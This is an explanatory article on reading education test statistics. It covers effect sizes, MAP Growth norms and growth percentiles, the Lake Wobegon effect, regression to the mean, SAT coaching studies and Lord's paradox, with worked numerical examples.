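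Across 66 estimates, reading one more word per minute corresponded to between 0.03 and 0.55 standard deviations. For example, an early reading programme in Uganda had an effect of 0.64 standard deviations on overall reading, and a similar one in Kenya averaged 0.46 across reading tasks. But the Kenyan children read 14 more words per minute than their comparison group, and the Ugandan children only 2 more. In the Ugandan comparison group, 96 percent of children scored zero for reading speed, so its standard deviation was only 4 words per minute, compared with 29 in Kenya. Rossiter and colleagues chose this pair because both programmes used the same test and similar methods, and they caution that not every comparison is this stark. When they ranked 85 results by each measure, the two rankings broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.82, although a programme in Yemen fell from 5th place to 58th.

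A standardized effect also depends on whether the analyst takes the standard deviation from the comparison group or the whole sample, and from before or after the programme. For the Yemeni programme, which raised reading speed by 3 words per minute, the effect ranged from about 0.4 to more than 1.0 depending on this choice alone. Of the 119 papers with standardized effects, 20 did not make clear which group the standard deviation came from.

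The Center for Global Development's *A Standard Deviation of What*, a short account of the same research, describes a donor choosing between two programmes of comparable cost. The programme in Nigeria had an effect of 0.42 standard deviations and the one in Colombia had an effect of 0.17. But the Nigerian children sounded out 1.5 more letters and read a third of a word more per minute, while the Colombian children read eight more letters and five more words. The working paper gives somewhat different figures, 0.46 and 0.27, with Colombian gains about half as large, but the order is the same.

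Raw figures are not enough either, because the same reading speed can mean different things in different languages. Comprehension begins at roughly 35 to 45 words per minute in languages with regular spelling, such as Setswana, but typically takes 60 to 70 in English. In addition, 60 percent of the papers used tests that the researchers had designed themselves, so outsiders can't tell what a point on them means. A standardized effect also shows how far a child moved compared with the differences among other children. Where almost nobody can read, for example, learning to read two words a minute may be a real step.

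Rossiter and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the raw effect alongside the standardized one, with the mean, standard deviation and shape of the distribution of scores used for standardizing. They also ask researchers to explain what children can now do that they could not do before. Researchers already have this information. The evidence comes from reading tests, mostly of reading speed, so the distortions may be larger or smaller in maths.

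### Multiples of usual growth

A multiple such as "2.5 times normal growth" is a gain divided by the usual gain, so it depends heavily on how small the usual gain is. On the American MAP Growth test, usual gains shrink steeply as pupils get older. According to the 2020 norms from NWEA, which produces the test, the usual mathematics gain from autumn to spring for pupils who start at their grade's average is 17.54 points in kindergarten and 1.18 points in grade 12, the last year of school.

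Suppose a twelfth-grader gains 3 points, about 2.5 times the usual gain of 1.18. Individual gains in grade 12 have a standard deviation of 8.75 points, so this pupil's gain is (3 − 1.18)/8.75, or 0.21, standard deviations above the usual. Now suppose a kindergartner gains 21.04 points, 1.2 times the usual gain of 17.54. Gains in kindergarten have a standard deviation of 6.63 points, so this child's gain is (21.04 − 17.54)/6.63, or 0.53, standard deviations above the usual. If gains follow a bell curve, the kindergartner gained more than about 70 percent of comparable pupils, while the twelfth-grader gained more than only about 58 percent, despite having the larger multiple.

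The next table shows what happens to a pupil who gains exactly 3 points more than usual in different grades.

| Grade | Usual gain | Standard deviation of gains | Multiple of usual growth | Standard deviations above usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 17.54 | 6.63 | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 12.60 | 6.26 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 8.13 | 6.38 | 1.4 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 3.60 | 7.41 | 1.8 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 1.18 | 8.75 | 3.5 | 0.34 |

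Multiples of usual growth become meaningless as usual growth approaches zero. In grade 12 reading, the usual gain from autumn to winter is 0.05 points, so a pupil who gains one point has grown at 20 times the normal rate. Negative multiples are also common. In grade 12 maths, the usual gain from autumn to spring is 1.18 points with a standard deviation of 8.75, so about 45 percent of pupils would score lower in spring than in autumn. High starting scores also tend to inflate multiples, because the usual gain is smaller for pupils who start above their grade's average.

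Averaging multiples across grades creates the same kind of problem as averaging individual normalized gains. Suppose a school has equal numbers of kindergartners and twelfth-graders. If the kindergartners gain the usual 17.54 points and the twelfth-graders gain 4.72, four times their usual gain, the average multiple is 2.5, but the pupils together gain only 1.19 times the usual total. To interpret a school-wide multiple, such as the "2.6 times" that the American private school network Alpha School advertises, readers need to know which grades it covers and how the school combined them.

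Converting gains into months or years of learning has the same weakness, because it also divides by usual growth. Three points in grade 12 maths would convert to two and a half school years. Baird and Pane (2019), quoted in the blog post *It's time we changed*, recommend "avoiding this translation in all cases". That may be too strict for young children, whose usual gains are large. In grade 3, "1.5 times" means 6.3 extra points, or about one standard deviation of gains, which is large by either measure.

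Even there, it is better to give the figures behind the multiple. For the kindergartner, a report could read: "Her score rose from 140 to 161 points. Pupils who start at 140 usually gain 17.5 points, so she gained 3.5 points more than usual. That difference is 0.53 of the standard deviation of individual gains."

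## Compare the scores with a suitable norm group

Calling a gain "1.2 times the usual" or a school "above the national average" requires knowing what is usual or average. Test publishers establish this by producing norms, which depend on whom they tested, when, and how they converted the scores to percentiles.

### How NWEA made its 2025 norms

The MAP Growth norms describe all US public schools and their pupils, including special schools for children with hearing or vision disabilities, but do not cover private schools. According to NWEA's *2025 MAP Growth Norms Technical Manual* (2025), the data came from 116 million tests that 13.8 million pupils in 29,720 schools took between autumn 2022 and spring 2024. Those schools make up nearly 30 percent of the country's public schools, but they are not a random sample, since all of them had chosen to use the test.

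NWEA compared these schools with all 102,268 public schools on 24 characteristics. The two groups were almost identical in poverty and racial make-up. The largest gap was in the share of schools from the Great Lakes states, which was 22.8 percent in the sample and 15.5 percent among all public schools. No gap reached 0.2 standard deviations, the usual threshold for a small difference, and NWEA concluded that the sample represents the nation. The comparison couldn't include MAP Growth scores, because other schools don't have any. It therefore can't show whether schools that buy the test teach better or worse than similar schools that don't.

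NWEA drew its samples from the pool of 13.8 million pupils. For each grade and subject, it randomly chose up to 2,500 schools, took about 80,000 of their pupils, and fitted a growth model to their scores. The pool is much smaller in the last years of school. About 2 million sixth-graders took the maths test, compared with 212,000 twelfth-graders. The average autumn score is a point lower in grade 12 than in grade 11, although the growth norms show pupils gaining 0.2 points from one autumn to the next. This is probably because the twelfth-graders who still take the test are a somewhat weaker group.

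The growth model treats each score within a school year as a starting level plus a steady weekly gain:

score = (average start + pupil's own difference) + (average weekly gain + pupil's own difference) × weeks of instruction + error

NWEA uses a separate starting score and weekly gain for the following school year because scores usually dip over the summer. It counts weeks of instruction, including holidays, from the first day of school in the pupil's district, since American school years begin anywhere from July to September.

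The printed norm tables assume tests in weeks 4, 20 and 32. In maths, third-graders usually gain 15.05 points over the 28 weeks from autumn to spring, or about 0.54 points a week. If a school tests in weeks 2 and 36, the usual gain over those 34 weeks is about 18.3 points. If its pupils gain 18 points and the school compares this with the printed 15.05, it will report strong growth when they grew slightly less than usual.

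For any given week, the model yields an average score and a standard deviation. A pupil's percentile is then

100 × Φ((score − average) / standard deviation)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve lying below z. NWEA therefore reads percentiles off a curve instead of counting pupils, and real scores don't follow the curve exactly. When it checked the model on pupils it had held back, 49 percent of seventh-graders scored below the 50th percentile in maths, which is about right. In fourth-grade reading only 44 percent did, so 56 percent of those pupils were "above average" on brand-new norms.

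### Growth among pupils with the same starting score

An achievement percentile ranks a pupil's score. A conditional growth percentile ranks the pupil's gain among the gains of those who started at the same score. To calculate one, NWEA first adjusts the usual gain for the starting score:

expected gain = G + (C / S²) × (start − M)

standard deviation of gains = √(D² − C² / S²)

Here M and S are the average and standard deviation of starting scores, and G and D are the average and standard deviation of gains. C is the covariance of starting scores and gains, which is positive if pupils who start higher tend to gain more and negative if they tend to gain less. Readers can calculate C from the printed tables as (E² − S² − D²) / 2, where E is the standard deviation of final scores.

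For sixth-grade maths from autumn to spring, M is 210.23, S is 15.99, G is 10.11, D is 8.10 and E is 18.47, so C is about 9.9. For a pupil who starts at 240, the expected gain is 11.3 points, and the standard deviation of gains is 8.1. If she gains 8 points, she is 0.41 standard deviations below the expected gain ((8 − 11.3) / 8.1 = −0.41), which puts her at the 34th growth percentile. Her school could truthfully advertise either that figure or the achievement percentile of her starting score, which was the 97th.

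The starting score makes more difference in reading. By the same formula, third-graders who start at 165 usually gain 11.8 points by spring, while those who start at 205 usually gain 6.4. A gain of 9 points is therefore at the 38th growth percentile for the first group and the 62nd for the second. Part of the difference is due to regression to the mean. Growth percentiles account for this in a typical pupil, but they are still a poor substitute for a comparison group.

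### Five checks on a norm claim

| Check | An error it would catch |
|---|---|
| Which population? | A private school compares its pupils with public schools, where on average 57 percent of pupils qualify for free or reduced-price lunches |
| Which year? | A school keeps using old norms after the publisher has replaced them |
| Which season? | A school looks up spring scores in the autumn table, where a third-grade maths score of 192 is at about the 70th percentile instead of the 34th |
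| Individuals or groups? | A school looks up its average score in the table for individual pupils |
| Level or growth? | A school presents high scores as evidence of fast progress |

A report can cover all five in one sentence, such as "Our eighth-graders' average autumn maths score was at the 60th percentile of US public schools on the 2025 norms". The testing profession has long asked for part of this information. A bibliography from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME, 2009) lists a standard that score reports should give the test date and the age of the norms.

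The population is the easiest of the five to overlook, because the word "national" seems to describe it fully. National norms are easy to exceed for a school whose families are much richer than average. Comparisons between AI models and "humans" also depend on which people took the test.

### Rank pupils against pupils and schools against schools

In the autumn 2025 norms for eighth-grade maths, individual pupils average 222.05 with a standard deviation of 18.33. Schools' grade averages have nearly the same mean, 220.48, but a standard deviation of only 9.59. Averages vary less than individual scores because high and low scorers within a school partly cancel out. If pupils were assigned to schools at random, the averages of grades with 100 pupils would have a standard deviation of only about 1.8. The actual standard deviation is about five times as large, mainly because schools serve different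 kinds of families and may also teach differently.

Suppose a school's eighth-graders average 230. On student norms, this is (230 − 222.05) / 18.33, or 0.43, standard deviations above the average, at the 67th percentile of students. On school norms, it is (230 − 220.48) / 9.59, or 0.99, standard deviations above the average, at the 84th percentile of schools. Readers need the school percentile to judge how good the school's results are.

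NWEA's *What can you do with the 2025 MAP Growth norms* uses height to explain the difference between pupil and school norms. A woman who is six feet tall is unusual but not astonishing, while a group of women who average six feet might be a professional basketball team. Likewise, a fourth-grader who scores 233 in maths in spring is at the 90th percentile of pupils, but a school whose fourth-graders average 233 would be above the 99th percentile of schools.

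NWEA warns that student norms make a school look more average than it is. This makes a weak school look better. An eighth grade that averages 210 is at the 14th percentile of schools, but a head teacher who uses the student table can report the 26th. Conversely, wrongly ranking a pupil on school norms exaggerates how unusual the pupil is.

The percentile of a gain also depends on the norm group. A school whose third-graders gain an average of 19 points in maths between autumn and spring is at about the 84th percentile on school norms, before any adjustment for starting scores. On student norms, the same gain is at the 69th percentile. NWEA's school norms describe one grade in one school. They don't suit a single classroom, because classroom averages vary more, or a network of many schools, because network averages vary less.

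### The Lake Wobegon effect

In the 1980s John Jacob Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, had teenage patients who couldn't read but had scored very high on school achievement tests. He recalls in *Lake Woebegone, Twenty Years Later* that they told him teachers had drilled them on the questions beforehand. West Virginia had the second-lowest income per head in the country and the third-lowest college entrance scores, yet its third-graders ranked at the 65th national percentile and its sixth-graders at the 62nd. Cannell wondered which states could be below average if West Virginia was above it.

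Cannell (1987), in *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools*, reported that no state was below average in the elementary grades. He wrote to all 50 state education departments and telephoned large school districts in the 18 states without statewide tests. All 32 states with statewide tests scored above the test publishers' norms, and so did most of the districts he surveyed in each of the other 18. In total, 2,857 of 3,503 districts, or 82 percent, were above the norm. The finding became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after the radio host Garrison Keillor's fictional town where "all the children are above average".

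The survey was rough. States sent whatever statistics they used, from percentiles to grade equivalents, and Mississippi's average was only 50.1 against a norm of 50. Cannell estimated that more than 90 percent of all districts were above the norm, partly by assuming that the wealthier states he had covered least would do even better. However, Education Week (1988) reported that a study by the Southern Regional Education Board had corroborated his main finding.

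More than half of today's pupils can score above average because the average comes from a norm group tested in the past. *Normed Tests Skewed To Find Most Pupils 'Above Average'* (Rothman, 1987) reports that most publishers renewed their norms every five to seven years. Cannell thought the age of the norms was a minor problem and that three other factors explained the high scores.

Cannell argued first that the norms were too low from the start. Three tests had new norms in the mid-1980s, and nearly every grade in the states that used them scored above the norm in the first year, when the norms could hardly have been out of date. But a new test's first customers may not be typical of the country, and Cannell's second explanation could also account for the early high scores. Norm groups included special education pupils, whom schools usually left out when they gave the test. If a state's pupils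 match the norm group exactly but schools excuse the lowest-scoring tenth, the middle pupil among the rest is at the 55th percentile.

Cannell's third explanation was that schools used the same questions year after year and taught them. In 1986, Washington, D.C. replaced a 17-year-old edition of its test with a five-year-old one, and elementary scores fell by 20 percentile points. Pupils losing the advantage of having practised the old questions could explain this drop. But the newer edition also had newer norms, so scores would have fallen even without such practice if pupils across the country had improved between the two editions.

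Publishers said that pupils had improved. Rothman (1988), in *Pupil Gains Not Just Mythical, Test Publisher Says Study Shows*, described a study by CTB/McGraw-Hill, which sold two of the six main tests. Its research director, Paul Williams, said, "The gains are real." Pupils who took one of the company's tests in 1987 scored higher than the 1981 comparison group by about 7 percentile points in reading, 11 in language and 14 in maths. In second-grade maths, a score at the 68th percentile in 1981 was at the 50th by 1987.

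Daniel Koretz of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, objected that the 1987 pupils were not a random sample. They came from schools that used the test, where teachers might have taught to it. This objection applies less to the company's other study, which compared national samples from 1977 and 1985 on a different test and found gains of about 10 points. Even if Williams was right, schools that claimed to be "above the national average" in 1987 had shown only that they were above the average of several years earlier.

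A better check is a test that schools have little reason to prepare for, such as the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey that tests samples of pupils. *Comparing State and District Test Results to National Norms* (Linn, Graue and Sanders, 1990) was the main academic follow-up to Cannell's survey. Its results suggested that the gains of the late 1980s were partly spurious, because NAEP results did not support them, according to *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991). Koretz, Linn and colleagues then gave other tests to third-graders in a district that put heavy weight on its own test. Their first results suggested that good performance on the district's test did not carry over well to the others.

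This evidence supports a mixed explanation. NAEP also showed some improvement in basic skills after the late 1970s, and RAND's *The Use and Misuse of Test Scores in Reform Debate* concluded that scores had risen but that achievement may have risen less. In an article published by the AFT, an American teachers' union, Linn lists old norms, repeated use of the same test form and the exclusion of pupils among the causes.

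Cannell later put more weight on cheating. His second report, from 1989, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Help Students Cheat on Tests, Study Charges*, accused teachers and principals of coaching pupils on the questions, allowing extra time and altering answer sheets. By then 48 states were above average, and the other two had recently switched to new tests.

Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, argues that researchers ignored this accusation and wrongly blamed high stakes, meaning serious consequences attached to the results. Only one of the tests in Cannell's reports carried formal consequences for pupils or teachers. According to Phelps, the tests instead had lax security in common, since districts could give them without outside supervision and even mark them themselves. To test this explanation, he subtracted each state's lead over the national average on NAEP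 from its points above the 50th percentile. The remaining excess averaged 10.6 points in states with lax security, 9.7 with moderate and 8.9 with tight.

These averages cover only 23 states, which described their own security, and Phelps calls his measure rough. Even at face value, they suggest that security explains less than 2 points of the excess. The other 9 points need an explanation that also applies to states with tight security, such as old norms or pupils left out of the test. His comparison of stakes doesn't clearly support his argument either. After the same adjustment, the excess was 11.4 points in states with high-stakes tests and 8.2 in the others, although the gap was not statistically significant.

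Cannell wanted publishers to produce new norms every year. Officials replied that this would cost millions of dollars and hide any real improvement. Chester Finn, then an assistant secretary of education, compared annual norms to redefining the pound whenever you gain weight, so that you "are always 162 pounds". But new norms change only the percentile, so a report that also prints the score itself can show both whether pupils improved and how they compare with others today.

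### The same score on the 2020 and 2025 norms

Old norms overstate a school's standing when pupils across the country have since improved, and can understate it when pupils have got worse. MAP Growth's 2020 norms predate most of the pandemic's effect on schools. Hashim's *How post-COVID norm shifts change the meaning of MAP Growth metrics* (NWEA) shows that a spring reading score of 180 in third grade was at the 15th percentile on the 2020 norms and is at the 22nd on the 2025 norms. A child who scores 180 now reads no better than one who scored 180 before, but ranks higher because a larger share of third-graders score below that.

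Growth in maths moved the other way. The usual gain for a sixth-grader who starts at 240 rose from about 8 points on the 2020 norms to 11.3 on the 2025 norms. The student who went from 240 to 248 would have been at the 50th growth percentile on the old norms, but is at the 34th on the new ones.

Part of this rise comes from a change in the test. In 2023 NWEA began introducing a new way of choosing questions that keeps them closer to the pupil's grade level. In its studies, pupils who took the new version scored slightly lower in maths in autumn in most grades, and higher in winter and spring, so they appeared to grow faster over the year. NWEA converted scores from the old version to match the new one before it calculated the 2025 norms. A school that uses the new version but compares its gains with the 2020 norms counts the effect of the test change as pupil growth. For third-graders, the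 usual maths gain was 12.60 points on the 2020 norms and is 15.05 on the 2025 norms, so a pupil who makes the usual gain today appears to have made about 1.2 times the usual gain when compared with the 2020 norms.

New norms also change the effect of rules that use fixed percentiles. Hashim describes districts that give extra reading help to pupils below the 40th percentile. A third-grader at the 40th percentile on the 2025 norms would have been close to the 35th on the 2020 norms, so some children no longer qualify although they read no better than those who did before. In maths, a teacher who must reach a median growth percentile of 50 can miss the target with the same gains that met it a year earlier. Hashim suggests either tying such decisions to grade-level standards or keeping the percentile and acknowledging that its meaning has changed. Grade-level standards are safer for deciding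 who needs help, because norms describe how well pupils usually read, which may not be well enough.

A report that covers years before and after the change should convert all its scores with the same edition of the norms. Otherwise, a school whose median third-grader scored 180 in reading both times could report a rise of seven percentile points.

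## Estimate the change that would have happened anyway

A school can use the right norms and still credit a programme with a rise that would have happened without it. A programme's effect is the difference between its pupils' scores and the scores they would have got without it. Nobody can observe the second set of scores, so every estimate of the effect depends on an assumption about them. A school that reports only a before-and-after gain is assuming that the scores would not have changed without the programme.

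### Regression to the mean

Suppose that a test has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. When pupils take it twice with no teaching in between, the average stays at 100 and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8. A school offers extra lessons to everyone who scores below 89, roughly the lowest 23 percent, and these pupils average about 80. Their expected average on the second test is

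average + correlation × (first score − average) = 100 + 0.8 × (80 − 100) = 84

The group will gain about 4 points even if the school cancels the lessons.

Treating each score as a pupil's lasting level plus luck on the day explains the 4 points. With a correlation of 0.8, lasting differences between pupils make up 80 percent of the variance of scores (180 out of 225), and luck makes up the rest. A low score usually reflects both in the same proportions, so of the 20 points by which the chosen pupils fall short of the average, 16 are lasting and 4 are bad luck. Their luck averages zero on the next test, so their average score rises by 4 points.

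The expected gain without teaching is (1 − correlation) × the distance below average, so an unreliable test produces a large one:

| Correlation between the two tests | Expected second average of a group that first averaged 80 | Gain without teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 84 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 96 | 16 |

According to *Limitations of the pre-post design*, psychological tests seldom have a retest reliability above 0.75 to 0.8. The chapter simulates children who score more than one standard deviation below average on a first test and then receive no teaching. On the second test, they averaged 1.16 standard deviations below the mean when the reliability was 0.8, but 0.23 above it when the reliability was 0.2, so they seemed to have caught up completely. Regression to the mean predicts an average of about 0.3 below in the second case, so chance also raised the scores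 of this small group.

High scorers also regress toward the mean. Pupils who average 120 on the first test will average about 116 on the second, so a class for gifted children that adds 4 points will seem to have no effect. A school that gives the lessons to everyone avoids this problem, because good and bad luck cancel out across the whole group. Regression also affects anything else picked for an extreme result, such as test questions that researchers keep because an AI model got them wrong.

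The simplest remedy is to test the chosen pupils again before the lessons start and report their new average, which will be about 84, as the baseline. The chapter credits Zhang and Tomblin with a similar solution, which is to choose pupils with one test and measure their progress with another.

Regression to the mean can also make a programme seem to help weak students most. *Weakest students benefit most from a customized educational experience for Generation Y* tested 65 dental students before and after a teaching session. The average went from 90.26 to 89.96 percent, but the 14 students who had started at 85 or below improved. *Blended learning of radiology improves medical students’ performance, satisfaction, and engagement* reports that the lowest quarter of 353 students gained 11.3 points while the highest quarter lost 3.6. The averages printed for the lowest quarter imply a gain of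 only 8.4. Scores before and after the course correlated at 0.30. With a correlation that weak, students who started low would gain more than those who started high even if the course helped everyone equally. Neither study had a comparison group that could separate regression from a real benefit to weaker students.

*Single group, pre- and post-test research designs* (2012) reanalysed data from a 2004 study by Marsden and found that learners with higher starting scores consistently gained less. The article attributes this to regression to the mean. Regression is probably part of the explanation, but the same pattern would appear if weaker learners really caught up or if the strongest were near the test's ceiling. This did not undermine Marsden's own conclusions, because the data came from a randomised trial and regression would have affected both groups alike. The article also reviewed 490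 education papers, of which 13 percent evaluated a programme or method. A quarter of those evaluations, about 16, tested a single group before and after, and their researchers did not mention regression as a possible explanation.

### Growth and practice

*Limitations of the pre-post design* points out that some toddlers who are late to talk catch up without help. Even children with severe language problems usually improve, though they may never reach the level of their classmates. Sellers of useless treatments benefit from this, because worried parents pay for a treatment, see their child slowly improve, and credit the treatment.

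Practice raises test scores faster than growth does. One of the chapter's authors tried a home exercise device that estimated her "brain age" at about 70, some 20 years above her real age. A few days later, the estimate was about 5 years below her real age. She had hardly begun the exercises, but she now understood what the tasks required. Giving pupils a second version of a test with new questions may not solve this problem, because they may have learned how to handle that kind of question. On some of the most reliable intelligence tests, practice effects last for years.

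In Bishop's language-training experiment, the untrained children's scores rose almost as much as the trained children's. The untrained children's gain was an estimate of how much the trained children would have improved anyway, and by that estimate the training added almost nothing.

Suppose the pupils who averaged 80 average 91 after the lessons, a gain of 11. The test is scored by age, so the average stays at 100 as children get older and ordinary growth adds nothing. Regression accounts for 4 points. If practice adds 3, the lessons added the other 4. Suppose also that a second group of pupils, chosen with the same cut-off, takes both tests but gets no lessons. It should rise from 80 to 87. Subtracting its gain of 7 from the first group's 11 also gives 4, and nobody has to know how much came from regression and how much from practice.

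This works only if the two groups are alike. The school's average pupils, who start at 100, gain 3 points from practice and nothing from regression. If the school compares the chosen pupils with them, the difference in gains is 8 points, twice the true effect.

### When families choose the programme: SAT coaching

A comparison group removes only the changes that both groups share. People who choose to join a programme may have improved more than others even without it. Coaching for the SAT, an American college entrance test, is a well-studied case.

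According to Briggs, in *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation*, coaching companies have advertised average gains of more than 100 points on the two sections combined, each of which is scored from 200 to 800. Some private tutors claim more than 200. Briggs used a national survey that followed American pupils through high school around 1990. He looked at 4,730 who had taken the PSAT, a preliminary version of the test, and later the SAT or a rival test. The SAT results were:

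| Measure | Maths | Verbal | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain from PSAT to SAT, all students | 33 | 27 | 60 |
| Extra gain of coached students | 17 | 13 | 30 |
| Coaching effect, adjusted for the PSAT score on the same section | 19 | 14 | 33 |
| Adjusted also for the other PSAT score, family background and school record | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Adjusted also for motivation and other preparation | 15 | 6 | 21 |

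A student could expect to gain about 60 points just by retaking the test a year later. A company that advertises a gain of 100 is taking credit for those 60 points. Coached students gained 30 points more than uncoached ones, but about a third of that difference disappears after adjusting for existing differences between the two groups.

Coached students came from richer families than uncoached students, studied for longer outside school and had more encouragement from their parents to prepare. They were also more likely to use books and private tutors. But the two groups had taken about as many maths courses and had similar grades in them, so a researcher who checked only school records would have thought them well matched.

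Some of the difference may remain after these adjustments, because a survey cannot measure everything that makes a student work harder. The sample also leaves out pupils who never took a college entrance test, 8 percent of whom had taken a commercial course. If the course showed some of these students that they would do badly on the test, leaving them out makes coaching look more effective.

*Effects of Coaching on SAT I* (Powers and Rock, 1998) found similar figures in a survey of more than 4,000 people who took the SAT in 1995–96, about 500 of whom had attended courses outside school. Its several methods of adjustment gave somewhat different answers. Education Week reported the average effects as 18 points in maths and 8 in verbal, while Briggs gives a range of 21 to 34 points for the two combined. The College Board, which owns the SAT, paid for the survey, and the researchers worked for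 the company that produced the test, so readers had some reason to suspect that they wanted a small effect. However, Briggs, who had no tie to test makers or coaching companies, found nearly the same effect.

Others have found larger effects. jefftk's *SAT Coaching* cites Buchmann's 2010 analysis of similar survey data, which estimated effects of about 30 points for commercial classes and 37 for private tutors after adjustment. *Redux*, from FairTest, a group critical of standardized tests, describes a tutor named Kaplan whose 34 students gained an average of 78 points in maths, while a control group gained 15. His course had 20 hours of classes and 7 to 12 hours of individual tutoring. One very good tutor could have a much larger effect than the average company. But the sample was only 34 students over six summers, and those who signed up for that much work were probably not typical. Kaplan's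 figure of 63 points is still better evidence than an advertised gain, because he subtracted what similar students gained without him.

### Lord's paradox

Researchers with a comparison group commonly either compare the two groups' average gains or compare their final scores after adjusting for starting scores, a method called analysis of covariance. The choice can determine whether a programme appears to help or harm.

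Here is an invented case:

| | Autumn | Spring | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme school | 90 | 96 | 6 |
| Comparison school | 100 | 104 | 4 |

Judged by gains, the programme added 2 points. Now suppose that within each school, pupils who start 10 points lower finish 7 points lower on average. A pupil in the comparison school who started at 90 would then be expected to finish at 104 − 7 = 97. Pupils in the programme school finished at 96, so on this analysis the programme cost them a point. Both calculations fit one formula:

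effect = difference in final scores − b × difference in starting scores

Comparing gains assumes that b, the slope of final scores on starting scores, is 1. Adjusting for the starting score instead estimates b from the data, here as 0.7. The two estimates differ by (1 − b) times the gap between the groups' starting scores.

The calculations disagree because they rest on different assumptions about what would have happened without the programme. The schools ended 8 points apart, and the estimated effect depends on how far apart they would otherwise have been:

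| Without the programme, the 10-point gap would have | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| stayed at 10 (comparing gains) | +2 |
| shrunk to 7 (adjusting for the starting score) | −1 |
| grown to 12 (neither method) | +4 |

The best assumption depends on why the groups started apart. If somebody assigned pupils to the programme because of their low autumn scores, part of the gap is bad luck and will close by itself, so adjusting is right. If the schools serve different neighbourhoods and their averages differ every year, the gap will probably persist, and comparing gains is more accurate. If pupils in the programme school were already falling further behind each year, both methods underestimate the programme's effect. The autumn and spring scores can't show which case applies, but scores from earlier years can help. A gap that has stayed at 10 points for three years is a reasonable argument for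 comparing gains.

The puzzle is named after Frederic Lord, a statistician who described it in 1967. He imagined a university that weighed its students in September and June to study the effect of its dining-hall food. *Lord's Paradox and two network meta-analysis models* simulates a version in which women's average weight fell from 56.20 kg to 55.75 kg and men's from 70.90 kg to 70.08 kg. One statistician compares the changes and sees no real difference between the sexes. Another compares men and women who weighed the same in September and finds that the men were heavier in June.

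The second result occurs because 63 kg is light for a man but heavy for a woman, so a man of that weight will tend to be heavier next time and a woman lighter. The same happens with test scores. Suppose two schools average 90 and 110, and scores on successive tests have a correlation of 0.8 within each school. With no teaching at all, pupils who scored 100 will average 98 on the next test if they come from the weaker school and 102 if they come from the stronger one. *Lord’s Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact* shows the same effect in simulated children whose abilities never change, and finds the error in published research on how children learn arithmetic.

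Lord concluded that there was "no logical or statistical procedure that can be counted on" to allow properly for differences that already existed between groups. Xiao, Higgins and Kasim (2017), in *An Empirical Unravelling of Lord's Paradox*, point out that his example had no control group, since every student ate in the dining halls. Each statistician therefore had to assume what the students would have weighed on another diet, and nobody could test either assumption.

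In *RCT in schools*, the blogger datarich(ard) (2023) shows how much the choice of method can matter. He used data from a job interview exercise about an Australian numeracy programme, whose schools started 31 points behind the others. Adjusting for starting scores gave an effect of 3.3 points with a standard error of 4.9, indistinguishable from zero. Comparing gains gave 9.9 points with a standard error of 3.8. He prefers the larger figure, arguing that disadvantaged schools would otherwise have stayed behind. But the exercise didn't include information on how schools entered the programme. If officials picked them because their scores were unusually low that year, the 9.9 estimate is too high.

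Random assignment gives the groups the same expected starting score, so comparing gains and adjusting for starting scores both give the right answer on average. The two estimates can still differ in a single trial, because chance may leave one group slightly ahead at the start. *Does Exercise Improve Cognitive Performance?* reports a consensus among methodologists that randomised trials should adjust for starting scores, mainly because the result is more precise. If scores are equally spread out on both tests and correlate at r, the error variance of the adjusted estimate is (1 + r)/2 times that of the gain comparison. With a correlation of 0.5, a trial that adjusts needs three-quarters as many pupils for the same precision.

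### Fifty estimates from English schools

To see how often the method matters in practice, Xiao and colleagues reanalysed 34 projects that the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, had paid for. These gave 50 estimates of effects. The researchers calculated each one in four ways, and three of the projects show the range of results, in standard deviations:

| Project | Starting difference | Final scores only | Gains | Final scores, adjusted for start | Gains, allowing for schools |
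|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated Reader | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Fresh Start | −0.36 | −0.20 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| SHINE in Secondaries | −2.64 | −1.66 | −0.02 | 0.14 | −0.02 |

The last two columns come from multilevel models, which allow average scores to differ between schools. In 30 of the 50 cases the groups started within 0.1 standard deviations of each other, and the choice of method usually made little difference. In eight cases they started more than 0.2 standard deviations apart.

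The largest reversals, such as −0.20 against +0.24 for Fresh Start, come from comparing final scores alone with gains, and few evaluators would use final scores alone for groups that started so far apart. The two methods in Lord's paradox, comparing gains and adjusting for starting scores, disagree less, but the difference still matters. For Fresh Start, comparing gains gives a clear effect of 0.24, while adjusting gives 0.07, which could easily be zero. The adjusted figure is the better estimate because the researchers assigned pupils at random, so the starting gap was probably bad luck. SHINE gave Saturday lessons to pupils who scored below a cut-off on the first test, which also favours adjusting. But its groups started more than two and a half standard deviations apart, so the adjustment relies on comparing pupils whose starting scores hardly overlap, and the margins of error around both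 SHINE estimates include zero.

Xiao and colleagues recommend multilevel models because the two estimates lie closer together in the last two columns. Part of this closer agreement arises because the multilevel analysis of final scores also adjusts for starting scores, which the simple comparison did not. For Fresh Start, the gain estimate was 0.24 with or without the multilevel model. Multilevel models help us judge how uncertain a result is when pupils are grouped in schools, but we can't use them to tell how a starting gap would have changed without the programme.

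### How alike the groups must be at the start

Since the disagreement grows with the starting gap, reviewers set limits on that gap. The What Works Clearinghouse's *WWC Handbook*, version 5.0, applies these to studies without random assignment and to trials in which the random assignment went wrong:

| Difference in starting scores | On a test with a standard deviation of 15 | Rule |
|---|---|---|
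| Up to 0.05 standard deviations | Up to 0.75 points | Acceptable |
| More than 0.05 and up to 0.25 | Up to 3.75 points | Acceptable only with a statistical adjustment |
| More than 0.25 | More than 3.75 points | The study fails |

Randomised trials that lose few participants are exempt, because their groups differ only by chance. The What Works Clearinghouse accepts a comparison of gains as an adjustment only if both tests use the same scale and correlate at 0.60 or more. Under its guidance for reviewers, if a study reports several starting measures in one subject area, a gap above 0.25 on any main measure normally disqualifies all the main results in that area.

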